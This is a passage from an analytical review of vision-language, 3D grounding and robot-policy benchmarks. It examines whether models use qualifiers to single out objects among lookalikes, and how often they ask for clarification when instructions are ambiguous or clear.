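| Qwen3.5, 27B | 92.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| ReferFlow, 2B | 94.6% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 67.7% |

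Youtu-VL beats GLM-4.6V-Flash by 5 points on RefCOCO but loses to it by nearly 10 on Ref-Adv. ReferFlow has the highest score on every benchmark, although it and the Qwen3-VL model it builds on are the smallest in the table. ReferFlow was trained to find the other objects that a description mentions before choosing the target, so size alone doesn't explain the low scores of other small models.

Dong, Yang and colleagues also published a subset of 1,142 descriptions, Ref-Adv-s, with scores for many versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The last row of the next table gives the calculated baseline for a program that always recognises the category and then guesses among the objects in it. With two or three distractors, for example, it chooses from three or four objects and is right 25–33% of the time.

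| Model | All | 2–3 distractors | 4–6 distractors | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, answering directly | 23.5% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, reasoning first | 44.4% | 48.6% | 40.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, answering directly | 57.3% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning first | 67.1% | 69.6% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning first | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 56.6% |
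| Category only, then a guess | 19–27% | 25–33% | 14–20% | 12.5% or less |

When it answers directly, the smallest model does about as well as the guessing program. This is roughly the score we would expect if it ignored the rest of the description, but it could also be using the description some of the time and drawing bad boxes at other times. The version that reasons first scores 21 points higher at the same size.

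The large models do far better than the guessing program, so they must be using the qualifiers, but they seem to do so unreliably. A model that always narrowed the choice to the target and one hard distractor, then picked between them at random, would score 50%. Many of the models that Dong, Yang and colleagues tested on the full benchmark score only slightly higher, and the researchers note that models often choose the hard distractor.

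Newer models have not scored much higher than earlier ones. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested two 2026 models on Ref-Adv-s. Qwen3.6 scored 65.1% and Gemma 4 scored 64.7%. Combining these two with a weaker model, Nemotron, and choosing the object that most of the three agreed on raised the score to 69.8%.

For about 22% of the descriptions, none of the three models found the target. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen for only 6%, so some descriptions must be hard for all of them. The models could be choosing the same hard distractor, but tiny objects or wrong labels could also explain the shared failures. Still, in a group of three similarly capable models, an answer was right 85% of the time when all three agreed and 31% of the time when only one model gave it.

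Commercial models are harder to compare because some are bad at writing coordinates. GPT-4o scored 12.1% in *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), where it had to draw boxes for a different set of descriptions. On Ref-Adv, where it could choose from numbered objects, it scored 52.3% when answering directly and 63.7% when it reasoned first. The latter was the best result on the full benchmark, but GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also wrote most of the descriptions.

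### Do more distractors make it harder?

Qwen3.5-397B's score on Ref-Adv-s falls from 68.0% to 56.6% when there are seven or more distractors. Sato, Sanda and colleagues report only 129 descriptions in that group, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way, but the gap between this group and the one with two or three distractors is unlikely to be due to chance.

On the full Ref-Adv benchmark, however, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answering directly, scored nearly as well with seven or more distractors (53.6%) as it did overall (54.1%). On the Ref-Adv-s subset, the same model scored 54.0% overall but only 41.1% on the most crowded images. The steep drop on the subset may therefore have more to do with which images it includes than with the number of distractors.

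Qwen3.6 doesn't show the fall even on the subset. Sato, Sanda and colleagues report its accuracy averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which gives lower numbers because the higher thresholds require more precise boxes. It averaged 50.9% with two or three distractors, 54.5% with four to six and 54.3% with seven or more. It also scored higher on descriptions with a negation, such as "not brown", than on the others (57.5% against 48.7%), perhaps because a negation names the feature that rules out the hard distractor.

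RefBench-PRO, which uses another set of pictures, has 6,000 descriptions in six groups of 1,000, covering things like an object's appearance, position and relation to others of the same category. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions and ten people corrected them. Gao, Li and colleagues divided the groups that test perception into difficulty levels by the number of distractors, and the models' average accuracy fell by 20.8% as that number increased. It fell more, by 25.6%, as the target got smaller. Objects in crowded pictures tend to be small, so size probably explains some of the effect of distractors.

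Overall scores are also much lower on RefBench-PRO than on RefCOCO, but part of the gap may come from stricter scoring. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, averaged 89.9% on the three older benchmarks and 71.4% on RefBench-PRO. RefBench-PRO averages accuracy over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, while scores on the older benchmarks normally use 0.5 alone. A stricter threshold can lower scores a lot. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on Ref-Adv-s drops from 68.0% to 34.2% at a threshold of 0.9, with the same descriptions and the same model choices.

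Even a clear decline wouldn't be evidence of the count rule, because a model that used the whole description would also have more objects to check in a crowded picture.

### Three tests that damage the description

To find out whether Ref-Adv avoids shortcuts, Dong, Yang and colleagues changed the descriptions in three ways and measured how much the models' accuracy fell. If a model still finds the target without some of the information, it didn't need that information. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

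| Description | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Replaced by "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |

The phrase "the one" doesn't describe the target, so any success with it comes from the picture or from training data the model has memorized. With this phrase, the model found more than a third of the targets in the older benchmarks and about a fifth in Ref-Adv. The lower rate is a real improvement, although Ref-Adv also has some smaller objects, which are harder to locate by chance.

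Shuffling the words reduced the model's correct answers by 29% on Ref-Adv and by 11–16% on the other benchmarks. This supports the view that Ref-Adv depends more on grammar. People would probably do worse with shuffled words too, so the drop shouldn't count against the model.

The third test is the most relevant to hard negatives. Dong, Yang and colleagues conclude from it that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts than the other benchmarks, but its results are less convincing. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the descriptors in each description, deleted one at random and rewrote the rest, so "the green chair near the table" might become "the green chair". Accuracy then fell by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv and by 4.6–5.3 points on the others, a difference of less than 2 points. The accuracy of the second model they tested, InternVL-3-14B, fell by 7.1 points on Ref-Adv and 4.7–5.2 on the others. As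 a share of the correct answers, the loss on Ref-Adv is about twice as large as on the others, but still only 11% for Qwen and 14% for InternVL.

If every descriptor were necessary, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit. A model could then score at most about 50%, unless something else revealed the target, and the results for "the one" suggest that little does. To reach 50%, the model would have to narrow the choice to two objects every time and then guess. If it kept making its original mistakes and guessed between two objects in the remaining cases, it would score half of 58.3%, or about 29%.

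The actual score was 51.9%. Suppose that a share s of the deletions made no difference and that the model scored x on the rest. Then

51.9 = 58.3 × s + x × (1 − s)

If x is 50%, s is about 23%, and if x is 29%, s is about 78%, so roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the deletions seem to have been harmless. Even the lower figure is a concern, because it assumes that the model does almost as well by guessing between the last two objects as it does with the full description, which would mean that the descriptor separating them was hardly helping. InternVL's score of 45.2% is below 50%, so it doesn't prove by itself that any deletion was harmless, but most of InternVL's correct answers also stayed correct after the deletions.

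The way GPT-4o composed the descriptions may explain part of this. Each description has one detail that separates the two lookalikes and another that separates the pair from the rest, and only the first is always necessary. In the example room, "green" alone would identify the chair near the table if the chair by the window were blue. The annotators checked that each picture had a hard distractor, but not that every part of the description was needed. ReaSCAN reports the same weakness in gSCAN's commands.

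The test may also be faulty. RefCOCO descriptions average fewer than four words, so deleting a descriptor should often leave little more than "man" or "chair". Yet a model still found the target 88.0% of the time, which is hard to explain when it found only 35.1% of targets with "the one". The language model that deleted the descriptors didn't see the images, and it may often have removed words that didn't matter or kept the meaning when it rewrote the rest. A better test would have people delete a descriptor and confirm that at least two objects fit what is left.

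### Finding the object and then describing it

A model can also fail after it has found the right object. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tried to separate this failure from failure to find the object. Their test, MIMO-Bench, is a set of questions about very crowded scenes. For example, one question about a shop with many bottles concerns "the blue handled bottle placed on the topmost shelf of the rightmost steel rack". Most of the questions are multiple choice and ask about a property of the object, such as its colour or pattern. A detection program found an average of 47.7 distractors per target, though this count includes some detection errors and some objects that nobody would confuse with the target.

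People answered 89.3% of these questions correctly for real photographs, and the best model, GPT-5, answered 52.8% correctly. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 34.3%. Two Gemini models scored above 70% on computer-generated scenes but only about 46% on real photographs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

In a further experiment on 800 questions, the researchers outlined the target in the image instead of describing it. This raised every model's accuracy, by 6.0 to 25.5 points and an average of 15.5. The gain was larger when the outline replaced a more complex description, as would be expected if the models had trouble identifying the object meant. Even with the object outlined, no model scored above about 65%.

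Finding the object is part of the difficulty, though apparently not the larger part. Thirteen open models averaged 39.5% on MIMO-Bench, nearly 50 points below people, so a gain of 15.5 points would close about a third of the gap. This is a rough estimate because the outline changes the picture and may hide some details. It may also understate how often the models choose the wrong object, because the wrong bottle can have the right colour.

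Removing distractors also helped. When Mundra and colleagues greyed out everything except a window around the target, most models did better with a smaller window, which left fewer similar objects in view. Cropping the picture around the target raised the thirteen models' average from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%. Both changes also make the target stand out more, so the improvement may be partly due to the target being easier to see.

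MIMO-Bench also has 400 counting questions, which come closer to what a hard negative requires. Correctly counting the chairs by the window would show whether "the chair by the window" refers to only one. When three objects fit the description, the models gave the exact number 35% of the time. When none did, they correctly answered zero only a third of the time, though this figure is uncertain because there are probably few such questions. Mundra and colleagues think the models were often counting similar objects that didn't fit. A robot that made this mistake would count two chairs by the window when there is one, and would ask a needless question.

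### Choosing the best match without checking the others

A model can choose the right object without checking that it fits the description, and this is clearest when the description fits nothing in the picture. *RefBench-PRO* includes 1,000 such descriptions, for which the right response is to draw no box. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.4% on descriptions that fit an object but rejected only 15.8% of those that didn't. Most other models almost never rejected one. When Gao, Li and colleagues instead asked five models a yes/no question about whether the object was there, the models scored between 46.8% and 64.2%, while guessing would score about 50%.

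*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with subtler errors. The benchmark has 1,005 descriptions, mostly of objects in categories with more than five instances in the picture. For 201 of them, people added or kept a small factual error so that no object fits. Most of the 25 models scored 0% on these, and the best score on the whole benchmark was 45.1%, by Qwen3-VL-235B. Lack of training on such descriptions seems to be part of the reason. After Li and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on some descriptions that fit nothing, it rejected 27.9% of the faulty ones, up from none. A household robot that behaved like the model before this training would in effect always act, whether or not the instruction was clear.

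Gao, Fang and colleagues also tested whether models can track every object that fits a description as it becomes more specific. In one part of their benchmark, a model might have to box all the chairs, then the chairs near the table, and finally the green one. The marking is harsh, because a step counts as correct only if the model boxes every matching object and no others. GPT-5.6 Sol got the final step right in 50.6% of these sequences but every step right in only 10.9%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 51.5% and 4.7%. The models often found the right object without having correctly identified the group it came from, and the size of that group determines whether an instruction is ambiguous.

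## Do 3D-scene and robot models use the words that single out an object?

Models that work with scanned rooms partly use qualifiers like "by the window", but they find an object much more often when it is the only one of its category. Robot policies, the models that control a robot's movements, often do far worse. In several tests, when the instruction named a new object in a familiar scene, the robot usually went for the object from its training.

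### The only sofa and one of several chairs

*ScanRefer* (Chen, Chang and Nießner, 2019) contains 51,583 descriptions of objects in 800 ScanNet scenes. Given a scan and a description, a model must draw a three-dimensional box around the object. The usual threshold for a correct box is again an IoU of 0.5, calculated from volumes instead of areas.

Chen and colleagues split the test items by whether the target is the only object of its category in the scene ("unique") or one of several ("multiple"). In the example room, the sofa would be a unique target and the chair by the window would be a multiple one. As long as the descriptions are clear, this is the same as the contrast between an ordinary clear instruction and a hard negative.

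The table compares the original system with M3DRef-CLIP, which Zhang, Gong and Chang introduced in *Multi3DRefer* (2023). The first row gives the score of a program that knows every object's category and guesses among those that match. The second gives the score from always choosing the best box among those the original system's detector found.

| System | Unique | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Category only, then a guess | 100% | 17.8% |
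| Best of the detector's boxes | 85.5% | 46.4% |
| Original system, with that detector | 51.7% | 19.5% |
| M3DRef-CLIP | 77.2% | 36.8% |
| M3DRef-CLIP, given the correct boxes | 89.3% | 49.1% |

The original system scored 32 points lower on multiple targets, but part of this gap comes from object detection rather than language. Its detector drew a good enough box for only 46.4% of the multiple targets, perhaps because chairs around a table are hard to separate in a scan. When the detector found the target, the system chose correctly about 60% of the time for unique targets and 42% for multiple ones, a gap of about 19 points.

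M3DRef-CLIP must be using the qualifiers to some extent. Given the correct boxes, it found 49.1% of the multiple targets, nearly three times as many as it would have found by guessing within the category.

Unclear descriptions caused some of these misses. Chen and colleagues had people check that each description fitted only one object, but Zhang and colleagues checked again and found that 9,324 of them (18%) were ambiguous. In *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), people given 100 of the descriptions found the right object only 69% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the unclear ones, people found the right object every time. The accuracy of a model called PQ3D rose from 63% to 70%, so it still missed 30% of the objects when the descriptions were clear to people.

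ReferIt3D has a similar split, but even its "easy" items have a distractor. *Language Conditioned Spatial Relation Reasoning for 3D Object Grounding* (2022) describes easy items as having one distractor and "hard" items as having more. Models choose from objects that people have already outlined. *ViewRefer* (2023) reports that, on human-written descriptions, the original system scored 43.6% on easy items and 27.9% on hard ones. The easy score is below the 50% that a program would get by recognising the category and guessing between the two objects.

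A later system, MVT, scored 61.3% on easy items and 49.1% on hard ones. Guessing within the category would be right no more than a third of the time on hard items, so MVT beat guessing by at least 16 points there, compared with 11 points on easy items. Its lower score on hard items therefore doesn't mean that it made less use of the qualifiers.

### Letting the model decide how many objects fit

ScanRefer and ReferIt3D assume that each description fits exactly one object. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption in Multi3DRefer, a benchmark of 61,926 descriptions. Of these, 6,688 fit nothing in the scene, 42,060 fit one object and 13,178 fit several. The model must draw a box around every object that fits and no others, which is close to judging whether an instruction is ambiguous.

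For a description that fits at least one object, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (boxes drawn + objects that fit)

If nothing fits, the model scores 100% for drawing no box and 0% otherwise. The table gives M3DRef-CLIP's scores.

| What the description fits | Given the correct boxes | Finding its own boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the category is absent | 74.2% | 81.8% |
| Nothing, but the category is present | 29.4% | 39.4% |
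| One object, without distractors | 84.1% | 47.8% |
| One object, with distractors | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Several objects | 67.2% | 37.9% |

A single target with distractors corresponds to a hard negative. When given the correct boxes, M3DRef-CLIP scored 32 points lower on these targets than on single targets without distractors. The gap was 17 points when it had to detect the boxes itself.

Even 52.3% may overstate how well it singled out the target, because F1 gives partial credit when a model boxes other objects along with the target. A model that ignores "by the window" and boxes all four chairs in the example room gets one box right and scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 40%. It would score 50% in a room with three chairs and 67% in a room with two.

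The number of boxes a model draws would be more informative. A model that draws one box in effect treats the description as clear, and one that draws several treats it as ambiguous. The share of single-target descriptions for which it draws several boxes would therefore be a false-alarm rate, which anyone with the model's answers could calculate. The F1 scores don't show this rate, because a low score could also come from one box around the wrong chair.

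M3DRef-CLIP, a 2023 model, seems to have relied heavily on the object's category. When a description matched nothing in the scene, the model correctly drew no box 74.2% of the time if the scene had no object of that category, but only 29.4% of the time if it had one that didn't fit the rest of the description. *Multi-Object 3D Grounding with Dynamic Modules and Language-Informed Spatial Attention* (2024) reports a better overall score, with the largest gains for multiple targets and for scenes with distractors.

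### Changing the description

The systems above specialise in finding objects, but Huang and colleagues also tested Chat-Scene, a 3D LLM that couldn't tell Ambi3D's ambiguous instructions from its clear ones. Their benchmark, Beacon3D, has 837 objects in 30 scenes. People wrote three precise descriptions of each object, then made each one progressively vaguer. For example, "gray chair next to the corner table" might end up as "chair", so any chair would be a correct answer.

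Chat-Scene was right on 62.7% of all descriptions, but it got all three precise descriptions right for only 44.3% of the objects. The drop is largely because the second score requires three correct answers per object. If each answer had an independent 62.7% chance of being right, Chat-Scene would have got all three right for about 25% of the objects, so its mistakes must be concentrated on certain objects.

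All the models in this part of the analysis failed more often on precise descriptions than on vague ones. We would expect this from models that recognise categories better than they use qualifiers, because a vague description has more correct answers. Beacon3D also leaves out objects that are hard to tell apart in words, such as several chairs around a table, so its scores may overstate how well models perform in rooms where a hard negative would be most useful.

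Less familiar wording causes a much bigger drop. For *ViGiL3D*, Chang, Wang and Gong (2025) had people write 350 descriptions with more varied language, such as "Locate the tallest appliance in the kitchen." At a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25, PQ3D found 57.0% of the objects in ScanRefer but only 10.8% of those in ViGiL3D. Even when given the correct boxes, it scored only 26.2% on ViGiL3D.

Chang and colleagues argue that older descriptions often include more detail than a model needs. gSCAN's commands have the same weakness. But ViGiL3D changes many things at once. Some of its descriptions fit no object, some fit several, and some mention printed labels that are illegible in the scans. The low scores therefore show that these models struggle with varied language, but they don't show that the models ignore qualifiers in particular.

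### Answering without the room

Some models can answer questions about a room almost as well without seeing it. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training "blind" versions of two 3D LLMs, Chat-Scene and LEO, on the questions and answers alone. The SQA3D benchmark describes where someone is standing in a room and asks questions such as "What is on my right?" On it, Chat-Scene scored 57.2% with the room and 51.4% without it, while LEO scored 52.2% and 50.6%. On ScanQA, the source of many of Ambi3D's instructions, the blind version of LEO scored slightly higher than the original, at 33.0% against 32.3%.

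Huang and colleagues found a similar result with LLaVA-3D, the best existing model in Ambi3D's main test. It scored 55.6% on SQA3D, while a small language model trained only on the text scored 50.0%. These results show that a 3D LLM can learn to rely on wording when the training data allow it. They don't mean that a model could guess Ambi3D's labels from the text, since the task is different.

Ma and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, Real-3DQA, by removing questions that could be answered without the room. They tested three 3D LLMs with the room and blind versions of them without it, and dropped a question if any of the models got it right both ways. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. Chat-Scene's score fell from 57.2% to 22.1%. Some of this fall was inevitable because Chat-Scene was one of the three models. The filter removed many of its correct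 answers, but removed its mistakes only when another model got the question right. GPT4Scene, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 63.3% to 36.9%.

A second test used four versions of each question, each for a person facing a different direction. If the person turns around, a whiteboard on their right is then on their left, so the correct answer to "What is on my right?" changes. Chat-Scene got at least one of the four versions right for 43.3% of the questions, but all four for only 0.1%.

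These figures look almost exactly like independent guesses. Chat-Scene's average accuracy across the four versions was 12.9%. If its answers from the four directions were independent, it would get at least one right 42% of the time and all four right 0.03% of the time. A model that represented the objects' positions should get some sets of four entirely right and others entirely wrong. This matters because a model must keep track of the viewpoint to use spatial qualifiers such as "to the left of the table" reliably.

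Training can reduce a model's reliance on text. Ma and colleagues trained Chat-Scene with more weight on answers that the blind model predicted poorly, and its score on Real-3DQA rose from 22.1% to 33.9%. However, its score on the original SQA3D fell from 57.2% to 48.9%. It got 591 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and the blind model had answered 413 of these correctly. A model that relies more on the room can therefore score lower on a benchmark with many guessable questions.

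### Robots that repeat a familiar task

Many robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for small changes in the objects' starting positions. In many of these tasks, a robot can tell what to do just by recognising the scene.

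*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing the instruction. The table shows success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Object tasks, with instruction | Object tasks, without | Goal tasks, with instruction | Goal tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
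| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT did the Object tasks as well without an instruction as with one. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so a policy can't tell from the scene which task to do, and all three policies mostly failed without the instruction. The policies can evidently use language when the training tasks require it.

Rewording the instruction is a much weaker test, because a policy that ignored every instruction would perform just as well after the change. In one part of *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions without changing the task, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a more recent policy succeeded on 83.9% of the reworded tasks.

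A more revealing test keeps the scene and changes the request. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and recorded how often each policy did the new task and how often it did the old one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in simulation and with real robots.

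The last column of the next table applies a measure from *MESA* (2026) called the language following rate:

L = S / (S + D)

Here S is how often the robot completes the requested task, and D is how often it completes a different one. The table counts only the original task towards D, so the true rates could be slightly lower.

| Policy | Test | Did the requested task | Did the original task | L |
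|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 0.4% | 78.6% | 1% |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18% |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 13.2% | 60.9% | 18% |
| π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, simulated | 11.5% | 69.5% | 14% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Jiang and colleagues, simulated | 0.5% | 90.9% | 1% |
| FastWAM | Jiang and colleagues, simulated | 0.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| LingBot-VA | Jiang and colleagues, simulated | 1.3% | 84.4% | 2% |
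| π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% | 7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Jiang and colleagues, real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues recorded which object each robot approached, because the robots might have understood the new instruction but been unable to grasp the new object. In simulation, the robots approached the requested object in only 0.5–13.0% of trials and the original one in 86.5–98.3%. Each scene had six objects, so a robot that chose at random would have approached the requested one about 17% of the time.

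The familiar object seems to attract the robot. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes, the average success rate on the new tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. But Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that still reached for the usual spot after the object was removed, and closed its gripper on nothing. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

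### The words get in but have little effect

These policies encoded which object was requested, but that information rarely determined the robot's movement. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activity, and the classifiers identified the requested object with high accuracy even though the robot usually went for another one.

Fang and colleagues found a way to give it more influence. At each step they calculate the movement that the robot would make with the instruction and the one it would make from vision alone, then exaggerate the difference:

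movement = vision only + ω × (with instruction − vision only)

With ω = 1 the policy behaves as usual, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. With a separate vision-only model, this extra weight raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The gain supports the view that the instruction had too little influence, although most attempts at the new tasks still failed.

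*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes another kind of failure, in which π0.5 sometimes performed a different task that it had memorised when an instruction named a new object. The instruction only determined which familiar movement the robot replayed.

The training data probably encourage this behavior. Fang and colleagues note that robot datasets usually demonstrate only a few of the tasks possible in each scene. The instructions are also repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

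### Why this isn't the count rule

The count rule requires both the instruction and the scene, because a model has to get the word "chair" from the instruction before it can count the chairs. The robots' shortcut uses only the scene. If a robot always dusted the chair by the window during training, it may dust that chair again when someone asks for the sofa.

The two shortcuts also cause opposite mistakes. A model that uses the count rule asks needless questions, while a robot that follows the scene never asks, even when it is about to dust the wrong chair. Any model that always acts, including this robot, would pass every hard negative in a test like Ambi3D's.

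Most of the changed-instruction tests are also easier than hard negatives in one respect, because the objects have different names. A robot could tell tomato sauce from alphabet soup without using a qualifier. A policy that fails these tests can't be expected to choose between two similar chairs, but one that passes might still ignore a qualifier such as "by the window". *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) comes closer to hard negatives, with scenes in which only the colour, size, shape, position or order identifies the target. *RoboFollow* (2026) also gives a single example, in which a robot told to pick up the red cube reached for a blue one.

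These results only partly apply to Ambi3D. The robots had trained on the scenes used to test them, often with one task in each, while Ambi3D's fine-tuned models are tested on 54 rooms that weren't in their training data. Each room also has many different instructions, so a model can't answer them all correctly just by recognising the room.

A hard-negative test for robots could detect both shortcuts by using two clear instructions in the same room, such as "dust the chair by the window" and "dust the chair in the corner". The robot would pass only if it dusted the right chair each time without asking. A robot using the count rule would ask both times, and one that relies only on the scene would dust the same chair twice.

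## Do models question instructions that are already clear?

By default, most vision-language models rarely question an instruction, whether or not it is clear. When researchers push them to ask more, they also start asking about things that are already clear. In one experiment with three models, the strongest push produced the wanted response to 86% of ambiguous questions, but it produced the same response to 66% of clear ones.

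In Ambi3D, a model labels an instruction, whereas the tests in this section measure how it behaves when it receives an ordinary question or instruction and can answer, act or ask for clarification. Clear items measure how often it asks needlessly. An item can show that the number of objects triggered a needless question only if it is a hard negative in the strict sense, with several objects of the named kind in the scene. Many of the clear items in these datasets do not meet this condition.

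### The default is to answer

RAcQUEt shows how models respond if nobody tells them to look out for ambiguity. Its main part has 500 ambiguous questions about 373 photographs. Testoni and colleagues sorted the replies into three classes:

- **Explicit:** the reply asks which object the user means, or answers for several of them.
- **Implicit:** the reply covers one object but identifies it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue."
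- **High risk:** the reply covers one object without identifying it, as in "The bus is red."

GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, gave explicit replies 43.3% of the time, compared with 91% for people. More than 79% of the replies from the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat were high risk. About half of people's explicit replies were questions, while the models' explicit replies only described several objects. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

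Some of the models seem to detect the ambiguity but leave it out of their final answers. When Testoni and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, 69% of its responses mentioned several possible referents in the reasoning, but the final answer rarely acknowledged them. Of the three models tested this way, the best explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in its final answer only 16.1% of the time.

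A second part of RAcQUEt has 240 questions that contain a qualifier but are still ambiguous. Each AI-generated picture shows two people of similar size and prominence. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and a version of Molmo almost always described both people. When asked "What is the assertive person wearing?", they usually described only one, although nothing in the picture showed who was assertive. A model following the combined rule would do the same, since any qualifier is enough under that rule. However, the models usually chose the person who fitted a stereotype, so they may have taken the adjective as real information about who was meant.

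RAcQUEt has no clear questions, so it can't measure how often a model asks for clarification it doesn't need. A model that always asked "Which one?" would get a perfect score.

### Questions that the context makes clear

Jang and Kim included clear questions in *AQuA*, a set of 7,200 questions about photographs. GPT-5 wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked the half used for testing. There are four levels, each with its own preferred response:

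- **Level 0:** the question is clear, as in "What food is on the baking tray?" The model should simply answer.
- **Level 1:** the question uses a word like "this" or "it", but one object dominates the picture. For "How many pillows are on it?", with a large bed in view, the model should explain that "it" means the bed and then answer.
- **Level 2:** two or three objects fit, and the model should answer for each.
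- **Level 3:** many objects fit, and the model should ask which one the user means.

Level 1 is the closest to a hard negative, because the question looks ambiguous but the scene settles it, though by prominence rather than by a qualifier. Jang and Kim scored each object mostly on size and partly on position relative to the centre, and chose pictures in which exactly one object scored above a threshold. The background may or may not contain smaller objects of the same kind. Level 0 doesn't control the number of objects either, so neither level consists of hard negatives in the strict sense.

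People mostly agreed with the preferred responses to clear questions. Three annotators chose between answering, listing and asking for a sample of 50 questions at each level. The majority chose answering for all 50 Level 0 questions and 48 of the Level 1 questions. For Levels 2 and 3, the majority matched the preferred response on only 32 questions each, partly because the annotators disagreed about when a list becomes too long.

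The table shows how often several models gave the preferred type of response. "Told the strategies" means that the prompt described the four types.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5, told the strategies | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told the strategies | 99.8% | 5.9% | 17.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
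| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on example answers | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then trained with rewards | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |

The scores near zero on Level 1 come from how replies were graded, not from needless questions. GPT-5-mini judged each reply without seeing the question, and it gave credit for Level 1 only if the reply explained what "this" or "it" meant. Most users would be happy with a plain answer like "There are two pillows on the bed", but it counted as a Level 0 response and therefore as a mistake.

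After training, the small Qwen model asked or listed when it should have and still answered at least 99% of the Level 0 questions directly. The wording may have helped, because Jang and Kim banned words like "this" and "it" from Level 0 and required an ambiguous term at every other level. A model could therefore learn to answer directly whenever no such word appears.

That rule can't be used on Level 1, where the second stage of training lowered the model's score by 15 points. This stage rewarded the model for choosing the right type of response, and it raised the Level 2 score by 21 points. After this training, up to 23% of the model's replies to Level 1 questions could have been needless questions or lists. Jang and Kim describe one in which the question was meant to be about a cat, but the model also considered the eyes of a sculpture. In another, it treated a set of objects as separate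 things and asked which one the user meant.

### Pushing models to ask

Riedler and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour from three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2) without retraining them. Half of their test questions came from AQuA, where the models were supposed to respond to an ambiguous question by listing the possible referents. The other half came from ClearVQA, a dataset that Jian and colleagues published in 2025, where the models were supposed to ask for clarification.

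Their method, activation steering, changes a model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it writes. It has three steps:

1. Take ambiguous questions and write two responses to each, one that asks or lists and one that commits to a single object.
2. Record the activations h⁺ for the first kind of response and h⁻ for the second, and average the difference: v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻).
3. While the model writes a new response, replace h with h + αv at five neighbouring layers. A positive α should make asking or listing more likely, and a negative α should make it less likely.

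Steering had little effect by itself. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on only 3% of the ambiguous ClearVQA questions with steering alone, 44% with a prompt that told it to ask when a question was ambiguous, and 92% with both.

The combination also made the models much more likely to ask when they shouldn't. Averaged over the three models and two datasets, they asked or listed on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions and 66.3% of the clear ones, even though the prompt's instruction was to do so only for ambiguous questions. Riedler and colleagues therefore added a classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether a question is ambiguous, and made α positive if the prediction is "ambiguous" and negative otherwise. With the classifier, the rates were 73.6% for ambiguous questions and 17.0% for clear ones.

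In terms of d′, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of question, this is a rise from about 0.7 to 1.6:

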